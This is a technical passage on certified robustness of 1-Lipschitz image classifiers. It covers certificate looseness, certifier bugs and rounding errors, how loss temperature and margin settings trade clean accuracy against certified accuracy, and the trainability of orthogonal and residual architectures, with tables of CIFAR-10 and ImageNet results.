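*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives both figures for a version of LiResNet with eight added orthogonal dense layers, called CHORD layers, trained partly on generated data. The attack is AutoAttack, which combines four separate attacks, and an image survives only if all four fail. The paper also lists accuracy under attack for the largest SLL network, whose certified figures appear in the tables of Hu and colleagues. All figures are for CIFAR-10:

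| Network | Clean | Radius | CRA | Under attack | Difference | Certification drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with CHORD layers | 87.0 | 36/255 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| LiResNet with CHORD layers | 87.0 | 72/255 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 9.8 | 20.4 |
| LiResNet with CHORD layers | 87.0 | 108/255 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 16.1 | 33.5 |
| SLL | 73.3 | 36/255 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| SLL | 73.3 | 72/255 | 55.7 | 65.4 | 9.7 | 17.6 |
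| SLL | 73.3 | 108/255 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 13.1 | 26.2 |

The difference column is the most that a perfect certificate could add to CRA, because a stronger attack might succeed on some images where AutoAttack failed. For the CHORD network, it is just under half of the drop from clean accuracy to CRA at every radius. At 36/255, the drop is 8.9 points, of which successful attacks account for 4.7 and looseness in the certificate for at most 4.2. For SLL, looseness could explain between half and two thirds of the drop.

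The SLL figures are uncertain by about a point, since published CRA values for this network differ by that much at 36/255. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which introduced SLL, reports differences of up to 4.5, 9.6 and 14.1 points at the same three radii, and up to 21.7 points at radius 1.

A loose certificate affects only the certification drop, so it can't explain the clean gap. If half of LipNeXt's 11.8-point drop on CIFAR-10 came from looseness, a perfect certificate would reduce its total gap from 19.8 points to about 14. On ImageNet, even eliminating the entire drop would leave the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt 27.1 points behind ConvNeXt-Base.

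The two bounds can also show whether one network is actually more robust than another. At 36/255 and 72/255, the CHORD network's CRA is higher than SLL's accuracy under attack, so its advantage can't come from a tighter certificate alone. At 108/255, the ranges overlap (53.5 to 69.6 for CHORD and 47.1 to 60.2 for SLL), so the bounds don't show which network is more robust.

Small differences in CRA are less informative about true robustness. *LipShiFT* (2025), which presents a 1-Lipschitz network modelled on vision transformers, reports that a CPL network is one percentage point more accurate than the largest SLL network under AutoAttack at 36/255 on CIFAR-10. Yet the largest CPL network has a lower CRA at that radius, 64.4% against 64.8%. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which introduced CPL, offers the explanation that the effective Lipschitz constant of these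 networks is smaller than the theoretical one, so their certificates understate their robustness.

The range is much wider for a network without orthogonal layers. Murray studied a dense ReLU network for CIFAR-10 whose training only discourages a large Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 0.141, about 36/255, the certificate covers 46.1% of all predictions, right or wrong, and attacks break at least 33.4%, leaving 20.5% unresolved. On handwritten digits, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of a similar network's predictions at a radius of 0.3, only 1.72 points below the share that survived their attacks.

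### Where the looseness comes from

The product bound is loose when successive layers stretch different directions. For example, diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1) each have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they shrink every input to a quarter of its length. A certified radius based on the product bound would be four times too small.

Activations and biases can make the product bound exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant by any amount. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example of ReLU(1000x) followed by a second neuron that computes ReLU(−1000y) from the result y. The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so the second neuron always outputs zero and the true constant is 0. They also prove that changing only the biases can move a network's true constant between zero and a value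 close to the product bound, which ignores biases. They cite earlier measurements on unconstrained networks in which the bound was between a hundred and more than 10²⁰ times too high.

Some of this excess comes from how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. This changes the product bound but not the network's outputs. For a small digit classifier, Kuang and colleagues calculated a product bound of 26.78. A method based on semidefinite programming gave a bound of 17.88 but took nearly five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling lowered the product bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, achieving more than half of that improvement.

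Orthogonal layers remove the alignment problem because they scale every direction equally. A product of square orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and MaxMin between them only permutes values, so the network's derivative is orthogonal at almost every input and the bound of 1 is exact. The bound is nearly exact when the layers are nearly orthogonal. Training with a limit on the product bound can also tighten it, because weights that raise the bound without helping to separate the classes bring no benefit.

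The second source of looseness is the use of one constant, L, for every image. L reflects the steepest place anywhere in the input space, but the scores may change slowly around a particular image. A local constant, valid only within the radius around one image, would give a larger certified radius, but it must be recomputed for every image, whereas the global constant is computed only once. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes the same looseness in terms of the outputs, noting that the certificate allows for every change in the scores of length up to L times the radius, including changes that no nearby input can produce.

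Orthogonal layers do not fully close the gap between certified and true robustness. Suppose a two-class network predicts one class when its score F is positive and the other when F is negative. If F(x) = |x| + 0.5, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the Lipschitz constant of 1 is exact. The certified radius at x = 0 is 0.5, yet the prediction never changes, because F never falls below 0.5. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to avoid such cases. The score of these classifiers equals the distance to the decision boundary, so the certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful attack.

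The √2 in the certificate adds a further loss in some networks because it covers the worst case, in which one score falls by as much as another rises. Whether this can happen depends on the last layer, where the margin between two classes depends on the difference between their rows of weights. If the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, their difference has length √2 and using √2 loses nothing. If the difference has length 1, a certifier that uses that length can prove a radius 41% larger. Tobler and colleagues' certifier does this, with a separate constant for each pair of classes.

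### Certificates that promise too much

A loose bound makes a certificate too cautious, but underestimating the Lipschitz constant L makes it false. Power iteration can cause this error because it approaches the spectral norm from below, and it may never reach the norm if the random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

Gram iteration approaches from above. It starts from A₀ = W and repeatedly computes

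Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁.

Each step squares the spectral norm, and a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm. Taking the Frobenius norm of Aₙ and then n successive square roots therefore gives an upper bound on ‖W‖. For W = diag(2, 0.5), whose norm is 2, the bound is 2.062 before any iteration, 2.002 after one and 2.000004 after two. Stopping early overestimates ‖W‖, so the certified radius is slightly too small but still valid.

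Tobler and colleagues built a certifier on this method and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In the process they found three exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo, a widely used training method that includes its own certifier:

- The power iteration code divides each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. When weights are small, the added number dominates and the estimated norm comes out too low. This is the bug behind the false MNIST certificates at a radius of 1.58.
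- The code certifies any output in which all the scores are equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. A gradient search found inputs of this kind for digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 classifiers.
- Weights near 10⁻³⁸ are so small that rounding gives a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the code then certifies everything.

To exploit these flaws, someone must choose the weights or craft the input. On normally trained networks, the GloRo code's CRA was only 0.01 points higher than the verified certifier's on MNIST and 0.22 points higher on CIFAR-10. These differences are negligible next to an accuracy gap of 20 points or more.

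### Rounding

Tobler and colleagues' proof applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Murray's counterexamples from March 2026 show that the bound is not loose enough to absorb the rounding errors of a network that runs in floating point. A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant holds for a floating-point network.

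The effect is tiny in ordinary networks, though it grows as precision falls. Murray found false certificates in 16-bit arithmetic at radii up to about 0.009. That is thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic, but only about a fifteenth of 36/255.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors far larger by adding huge constants that later cancel, as Murray did on CIFAR-10. In a digit classifier, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certificates stayed the same, but subtracting two huge numbers left rounding errors about a million times larger than before. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 24 certified test images now had a counterexample within the stated radius of 0.3. A similar change invalidated 204 certificates on a dataset of clothing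 images.

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies an image only if

margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every competing class, where ε is the radius, L is the constant for that pair of classes, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it everywhere within the radius. This check rejected every false certificate in the study. It costs little on MNIST, where CRA falls from 95.40% to 95.17%, but on CIFAR-10 CRA falls from 35.95% to 16.96%. Measuring the actual rounding error at each image with a 64-bit run raises it again to 27.52%. Most of the lost certificates are probably true, since Murray's searches found no counterexamples among ordinary test images; the worst-case allowance is simply much larger than the typical error.

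### What this means for the largest networks

LipNeXt trains in the 16-bit format bfloat16, and its weights are corrected at the end of each epoch but are only approximately orthogonal in between. The approximation is less of a concern than the 16-bit format, because weights saved just after a correction contain rounding error but no accumulated truncation error.

Rounding is harder to rule out. Murray's certifier rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the format's relative rounding error is 1 or more, because its allowance for rounding becomes too large to be useful. In bfloat16 that error is up to 1/256, so a layer must have fewer than 256 inputs, and the ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have 4,096 or 5,792. The certificates could still be correct. Many processors add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which is far more accurate, but Murray leaves the analysis of such hardware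 to future work. Running the trained network in 32-bit arithmetic would also avoid the limit, although the theory doesn't yet cover LipNeXt's pooling layer, which takes square roots.

Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, one of them the transpose of another, for a total of 96. If rounding left every matrix with a norm of 1.001, the product bound would be 1.10 instead of 1, and the certified radii would be up to 10% too large. On CIFAR-10, where CRA falls from 73.2% at 36/255 to 58.8% at 72/255, correcting the radii would lower the 256-million-parameter network's CRA by roughly 1.5 points. The norm of 1.001 is a guess, but Gram iteration could replace it with a proven upper bound for each final matrix. This need not take long, since Murray's 64-bit version took 19.5 seconds for the dense CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours for Tobler and colleagues' exact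 arithmetic.

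## How much accuracy is given up by the choice of loss?

A tighter certificate can't raise clean accuracy, so the clean gap must come from the network or its training. Much of it comes from the training loss, which determines how large a margin the network learns to produce. One CIFAR-10 experiment changed only the permitted Lipschitz constant, which has the same effect as changing a setting of the loss, and clean accuracy rose from 63.1% to 88.6%. But the most accurate network certified almost no images at a radius of 36/255.

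### The same boundary with smaller scores

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Lipschitz constraint by itself does not reduce a classifier's accuracy, because dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves every prediction unchanged. The constraint limits the slope of the scores, but a 1-Lipschitz function can still have any decision boundary that an L-Lipschitz function can have, however intricate.

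A ReLU network can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and shrinking the biases to match. If the norms multiply to 790,000, as AlexNet's do, a margin of 10 shrinks to about 0.000013 and certifies a radius of about 0.000009. The rescaled layers aren't orthogonal, so the argument applies to 1-Lipschitz functions in general but doesn't show what a given orthogonal architecture can learn.

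Béthune and colleagues also tested the claim by giving the CIFAR-100 training images random labels. A 1-Lipschitz network with just two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons fitted 99.96% of these labels. With a margin-based loss instead of cross-entropy, the same design fitted 99.8% of them and certified 91% of the images at a radius of 36/255. Such a network has memorized its training images and is no better than chance on new ones, but it had enough freedom to fit a hundred arbitrary classes with a useful margin.

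### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class t. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, sometimes after dividing them by a temperature τ:

p_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/τ. Training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 1/32 is therefore the same as training a 32-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 1. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by τ instead, so a high τ in their paper corresponds to a low τ here.) Multiplying the input pixel values by a constant has the same effect, so temperatures from different papers are comparable only if the papers scale their images the same way.

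The predicted class doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but cross-entropy does. Suppose a ten-class network gives all nine wrong classes the same score. The correct class then has the probability

p_t = 1 / (1 + 9·exp(−M/τ)),

where M is the margin. At τ = 1, the margin of 0.2 needed for 36/255 yields a probability of only 12%, barely above the 10% of a blind guess, so the loss stays close to its starting value. A probability of 90% would take a margin of 4.39, which corresponds to a certified radius of 3.1, or 22 times 36/255. At τ = 1/32, a margin of 0.2 already yields 98.5%, and the network has little left to gain by enlarging it.

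At τ = 1, a 1-Lipschitz network can lower its loss more by enlarging the margins of easy images than by correcting hard ones. Béthune and colleagues show this on artificial data in which each class has a large cluster with 90% of the points and a small one with 10%. The function that minimizes the loss treats the small clusters as noise when the temperature is high, but fits them when the temperature is lowered. Cross-entropy has a well-defined minimum under the Lipschitz constraint, but the function that reaches it may not make the fewest errors.

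They blame the default temperature of 1 for part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported. With a suitable temperature, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. In another series of experiments, without data augmentation, clean accuracy rose from 40.6% to 62.8% as the temperature fell from 4 to 1/8. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255 peaked at 44.6% with a temperature of 1/2 and fell to 30.8% at 1/8.

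Scaling a 1-Lipschitz network's scores improves its accuracy only if it is done during training. Chiron and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that multiplying the finished network's scores by about 1.85 best matched its confidence to its accuracy. This changed neither its predictions nor its certified radii. When they instead varied the Lipschitz constant before training, the best match came at about 32. The looser limit led that network to learn a different function, and it was 23.6 percentage points more accurate.

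### Losses that reward a margin

The hinge loss sets the required margin directly:

max(0, m − M).

The hinge loss falls steadily as the margin M grows and is zero once M reaches m, so an image that already has margin m no longer influences training. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 0.2 is just enough to certify robustness at radius 36/255. Setting m higher leaves room for test images, whose margins tend to be smaller than those of training images.

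The hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, or HKR, adds a reward for margin that never runs out:

−M + α·max(0, m − M).

The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss behaves like the hinge loss when α, the weight on its hinge term, is large. At α = 0, it rewards only the average margin, counting the margins of misclassified images as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be almost as inaccurate as random guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line, with 20 points of one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 of the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. A 1-Lipschitz zigzag separates them perfectly. But a 1-Lipschitz function with the largest possible average margin rises by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second, and can fall by at most 1 before the following pair. It therefore rises overall from left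 to right, and no threshold on it classifies more than 22 of the 40 points correctly. Since both functions are 1-Lipschitz, the errors are due to the loss and not the Lipschitz constraint.

Many recent networks use cross-entropy with an offset ξ, which lowers the correct class's score before the softmax:

−log p_t, where p = softmax((z − ξy)/τ)

and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A network must now have a margin of ξ merely to put the correct class level with its strongest rival. The temperature determines how much further margin is worth having. As τ approaches zero, τ times this loss approaches max(0, ξ − M), so the offset version is a smoothed hinge loss with m = ξ. Lipschitz-margin training, the 2018 method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, fits the same formula. Adding √2·c·L to every wrong class has the same effect on the softmax as subtracting it from the correct one,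 so the method is cross-entropy with ξ = √2·c·L.

GloRo adds an extra class to the network's output, which stands for "not certified at radius ε". If k is the predicted class, the extra score is

max over j ≠ k of zⱼ + √2·L·ε,

or the same expression with a tighter constant for each pair of classes. The predicted class beats the extra class exactly when the certificate covers ε. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged list, and since the extra class is never the correct label, the network can lower its loss by certifying more of its correct predictions.

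EMMA (efficient margin maximization) adds √2·L·εⱼ to the score zⱼ of each wrong class and adjusts εⱼ during training, up to a target radius. A network still far from the target therefore faces a milder requirement than it would with a fixed offset. Lai and colleagues use EMMA in BRONet with a target radius of 108/255 on CIFAR and 72/255 on ImageNet, and combine it with a loss of their own.

### Logit annealing and the capacity argument

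That loss, logit annealing, multiplies the offset cross-entropy by a factor that fades as an image becomes easy:

−τ·(1 − p_t)^β·log p_t.

Lai and colleagues use β = 5, τ = 0.75 and, in BRONet, ξ = 2. The factor (1 − p_t)⁵ is 0.59 when the correct class has a probability of 0.1, 0.03 at 0.5 and 0.00001 at 0.9. Images with large margins therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the network learns mainly from the others.

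Logit annealing is meant to replace certificate regularization, which subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy. That term rewards extra margin at the same rate however large the margin is, so easy images keep influencing the weights. It also switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified, which makes training less stable. On CIFAR-100, certificate regularization raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275 but increased the variance by 37%, because a few images gained very large radii. Logit annealing raised the median to 0.284 and increased the variance by only 9%.

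Lai and colleagues justify the design with an argument about limited capacity. They consider a margin loss that is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for a margin of at least m, and changes linearly in between. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of n training images, its average on those images is at least

P − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P is the network's error rate on new images and R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the permitted networks can fit random labels. They also show that R is at most L/m times the average length of an image vector. A small Lipschitz constant limits R, they reason, so the network can't give every training image a large margin and should spend its capacity where it helps most.

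The theorem is too weak to establish this for real images. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of roughly 30, so for L = 1 and m = 0.2 the limit on R is about 150. The lower bound on the loss is then around −300, which is uninformative because the loss can't be negative. The random-label experiment is evidence against the claim, since a small 1-Lipschitz network certified 91% of arbitrarily labelled images at 36/255. Better support comes from the training runs of Lai and colleagues, in which no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ.

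The measured gains are real but small. This table gives the change in percentage points when they added logit annealing to the larger BRONet, without generated data:

| Dataset | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

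The benefit is larger on the datasets with more classes. In a separate ablation on ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time, and the loss contributed more than half of the total improvement. It raised CRA at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, then a different pooling layer raised it to 37.1% and the BRO layers to 37.6%.

It is less clear that the gain comes from annealing. On a smaller network for CIFAR-100, CRA at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% as β went from 1 to 7, and Lai and colleagues report no run with β = 0, which would remove the annealing but keep the offset and temperature. Their loss raised that network's CRA by 1.3 points over plain cross-entropy, but an offset alone might have produced much of that gain. At 108/255, raising β lowered CRA from 17.2% to 16.1%, which is expected because the annealing factor stops rewarding large margins.

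### A sweep from tight to loose

Changing how much margin the loss rewards affects accuracy far more than refining the loss's formula. Chiron and colleagues measured this in July 2026 by training the same constrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits on its Lipschitz constant. They divided each limit evenly among 18 layers, so at L = 128 each layer could magnify distances by up to 1.31 times. They trained each network for about 2,200 epochs, and the figures are averages over three runs.

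The second column of the table gives the certified radius at which the correct class reaches a probability of 90%, calculated with the formula above and assuming equal scores for the wrong classes. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a distance of 0.5, about 3.5 times 36/255. Accuracies are percentages.

| L | Radius at 90% probability | Clean | Points behind the ordinary ResNet-18 | CRA at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
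|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 792/255 | 63.1 | 29.8 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 198/255 | 78.2 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 50/255 | 85.5 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 25/255 | 86.7 | 6.2 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 6/255 | 88.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| No limit | – | 92.95 | 0 | – | 0.3 |

Raising the Lipschitz constant L from 1 to 4 adds 15.0 points of clean accuracy and 6.2 points of CRA, so L = 1 is a poor choice on both measures for this network and loss. The L = 1 network gave its predictions an average probability of about 40%, although 63% were correct. Chiron and colleagues explain that the limit on the slope prevents the network from following sharp transitions between classes, so it spreads probability over several classes. Part of the clean accuracy gap in older papers may therefore have been avoidable where they combined a constant of 1 with an untuned temperature.

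Raising L beyond 4 recovers 10.4 of the 14.8 points of clean accuracy that still separate the network from the ordinary ResNet-18, but its CRA falls from 62.1% to 0.8%. For each point of clean accuracy gained, CRA falls by about two points between L = 4 and L = 16 and by about 13 between L = 16 and L = 32. At L = 32, an image can reach a probability of 90% with a certified radius of only 25/255, so the loss does little to push the radius up to 36/255.

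Loosening the limit lowers certified accuracy much faster than it lowers robustness, so even a loose limit makes a network harder to attack. At L = 128, certified accuracy at 36/255 is almost zero, but the network still classifies 32.8% of the images correctly under attack at 0.5, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary network.

At L = 128, the constrained network is still about four points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-18, and the constraint may not be responsible for the whole gap. The constrained network uses orthogonal convolutions instead of unconstrained ones, MaxMin instead of ReLU and, in place of batch normalization, a step that centres the signals without rescaling them. The constrained networks were also trained for 2,200 epochs, compared with 100 for the ordinary one. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points between L = 32 and L = 128, the loosest limit tested, so loosening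 it more might narrow the gap further.

Adding an offset to LiST is another way to choose a point on this curve. After each epoch, LiST tightens the limit L if the network is overconfident on held-out images and loosens it if the network is underconfident. Without an offset, L settled at 34.7 on CIFAR-10 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The network reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% CRA, but a separate ablation of the same setting gives a CRA of 25.8%, so CRA in this steep part of the curve is uncertain by several points. An offset of 3 gave 76.9% clean accuracy and 63.1% CRA, nearly the same trade-off as fixing L at 4.

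Matching a network's confidence to its accuracy is a poor guide when the goal is certified robustness. On CIFAR-100, LiST without an offset reached 57.3% clean accuracy, about the same as the larger LipNeXt, but its certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 10.4%, against LipNeXt's 44.1%.

### Robust training without a Lipschitz limit

Adversarial training lowered the ordinary ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 87.0% but raised its accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 from 0.3% to 61.9%. A second adversarial training method gave 88.8% clean accuracy and 58.1% under attack. The two methods therefore lowered this architecture's clean accuracy by four to six points, with the same 50,000 training images.

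The constrained network at L = 32 has almost the same clean accuracy as the first of these, 86.7%, but its accuracy under attack is only 41.9%. The most robust constrained network, with an offset of 3, reaches 53.0% under attack, and its clean accuracy is ten points lower. The demand for robustness therefore can't explain the whole gap, because adversarial training achieves more robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. However, it provides no certificates, whereas the constrained networks with tight limits do. Adversarial training also targets accuracy under attack directly, while cross-entropy under a Lipschitz limit does so only through the margin, which must be large enough for the steepest slope anywhere.

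### One architecture, two sets of loss settings

The same trade-off appears at the scale of ImageNet. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, the paper that introduced AOC, reports pairs of networks with similar architectures but different loss settings, one tuned for accuracy and the other for robustness:

| Dataset | Tuned for | Parameters | Clean | CRA at 36/255 |
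|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 2.3M | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robustness | 41.3M | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 53.1M | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Robustness | 53.1M | 42.1 | 26.3 |

The CIFAR-10 networks differ in both size and loss settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. But the more accurate network is 18 times smaller, so a lack of parameters can't explain the other's 17.5-point deficit. The smaller network's 91.5% accuracy is also within 1.5 points of the ordinary ResNet-18's and higher than that of every network in the sweep, which suggests that the four-point gap at L = 128 is partly due to the sweep's architecture and training.

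On ImageNet, tuning the loss for robustness lowers clean accuracy by 26.1 points and raises certified robust accuracy (CRA) by 26.3 points, with the number of parameters unchanged. ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% accuracy, 34.0 points more than the robust network. The loss settings account for about three quarters of that difference, and the other 7.9 points remain even when the network keeps no extra margin. Against the stronger ConvNeXt-Base, the loss settings account for 62% of the difference, and 15.9 points remain.

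The one-for-one trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA isn't fixed. LipNeXt with two billion parameters beats the robust AOC network on both measures, with 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% CRA, so better designs and larger networks can improve both. Yet the accurate AOC network, which is just as strictly 1-Lipschitz, has 11.2 points higher clean accuracy than LipNeXt with about a fortieth of the parameters. Much of LipNeXt's low clean accuracy on ImageNet must therefore come from the margins that its training rewards.

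## Are these networks harder to train?

When Boissin and colleagues tuned an AOC network on ImageNet for accuracy alone, it was still 7.9 points less accurate than ResNet-50. One possible reason is that existing 1-Lipschitz architectures could achieve higher accuracy, but gradient descent doesn't reach it in the usual number of steps.

The best evidence comes from pairs of networks in which one can represent everything the other can. If the more flexible network does worse on the training objective, training failed to find a better solution that exists. Test accuracy is less direct evidence because overfitting can also lower it.

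### What orthogonality gained in 2019

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* compared spectral normalization and BCOP in the same CIFAR-10 network, using a hinge loss set for a certified radius of 0.5. With spectral normalization, the network reached 67.5% clean accuracy and 53.6% certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255. With BCOP, it reached 72.2% and 58.3%.

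Spectral normalization allows any kernel with a norm of at most 1, including every kernel BCOP can produce, but training didn't produce them. By the end of training, many singular values of the normalized layer had fallen to nearly zero, whereas BCOP keeps them all at 1. The paper attributes this partly to how spectral normalization enforces its limit. Constrained gradient descent normally moves to the nearest permitted matrix after each step. For diag(2, 0.5), that matrix is diag(1, 0.5), but spectral normalization returns diag(1, 0.25), shrinking a direction that was already within the limit.

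A second experiment almost entirely avoids the question of overfitting. The networks had to make the difference between their average outputs on real and generated images as large as possible. With MaxMin activations, BCOP reached a difference of 9.91 and spectral normalization reached 7.39, about a quarter less.

Orthogonal convolutions form many disconnected families, and small gradient steps can't move a layer from one family to another. For 2 × 2 kernels with n channels, there are at least 2(n + 1)² families, or 8,450 for 64 channels. BCOP addresses this by doubling the number of channels, which lets a single family reproduce every convolution that BCOP could construct with the original number. The separation seems to matter little in practice, since SOC is among the most accurate designs in later comparisons even though all SOC layers belong to one connected set. They are connected because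 shrinking a SOC layer's exponent to zero continuously turns the layer into the identity.

### Accuracy falls with depth

Adding layers to an orthogonal network shouldn't make it worse in principle. A new layer could be the identity, and a second MaxMin leaves pairs that are already sorted unchanged. Nevertheless, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, found that accuracy dropped sharply in deep networks. They trained LipConvnets, plain convolutional networks with SOC layers, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The number in each name is the number of convolutions after the first. The table also shows a revised version, and CRA is at 36/255:

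| Network | Original clean | Original CRA | Revised clean | Revised CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 76.7 | 60.1 | 79.4 | 67.1 |
| LipConvnet-15 | 77.8 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 67.0 |
| LipConvnet-25 | 77.2 | 62.5 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| LipConvnet-30 | 74.4 | 59.7 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| LipConvnet-35 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 78.6 | 65.9 |
| LipConvnet-40 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 78.4 | 65.5 |

The original version loses 6.5 points of clean accuracy and 7.0 points of CRA when its depth increases from 15 to 40 layers. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause because SOC and MaxMin preserve the gradient's length. The deeper network also had no obvious lack of expressive power, although an SOC layer can't form an exact identity because SOC rescales its kernel to a fixed norm.

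The revised version has the same number of SOC layers, but Singla and Feizi replaced the last linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer. They trained this small network on perturbed copies of its inputs. The layers before it are 1-Lipschitz, so a radius certified at the small network's input also holds for the image. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the larger of two values, with a layer that outputs the distance from the pair to a trainable curve.

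The drop from 15 to 40 layers then shrank to 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of CRA. On CIFAR-100, CRA rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.7%, whereas in the original version it had fallen from 34.5% to 28.5%. A network with 41 SOC layers is therefore trainable. But the extra layers still did not help on CIFAR-10, where the shallowest revised network has the highest CRA.

### Residual layers that keep the bound tight

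Residual connections made ordinary deep networks trainable. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g usually contains two or three layers with activations between them. If g(x) is small at the start of training, the block is close to the identity, so signals and gradients pass through it easily.

The usual Lipschitz bound for a residual block x + g(x) is 1 + K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of g. With K = 1, the bound is 2 per block and 4,096 for twelve blocks. The bound is exact only if some change in the input changes g's output by the full factor K in the same direction, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. For g(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input but the bound is 1.5, so training must shrink the weights to compensate for magnification that doesn't occur.

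*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, which solves the problem by making g a single convolution and applying the activation after the addition. Adding the input to the convolution's output is equivalent to a single convolution whose kernel has an extra 1 at its centre for each channel. Power iteration can estimate the norm of this combined convolution directly, so the bound no longer treats the two paths separately.

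A LiResNet block can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary convolution, so comparing them tests training rather than expressive power. Hu and colleagues trained both, and a conventional residual network, with the same loss and 256 channels. The table gives CRA at 36/255:

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutions | Conventional residual blocks | LiResNet blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
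| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | Did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | Did not converge | 33.6 | 38.0 |

With twelve blocks, writing the same convolution as x + g(x) raises CRA on CIFAR-10 by 7.1 points, which is strong evidence that deep plain networks are poorly optimized. But the best LiResNet scores only 2.6 points higher than a plain network with six layers, which a practitioner could have used instead. Greater depth no longer hurts LiResNet, but tripling it adds only 1.1 points.

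*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* hypothesizes that small overestimates in the layers' Lipschitz bounds multiply and over-constrain very deep networks, but it doesn't measure the overestimates. If each block's bound were 2% too high, the product would be 27% too high after twelve blocks and 43% after eighteen.

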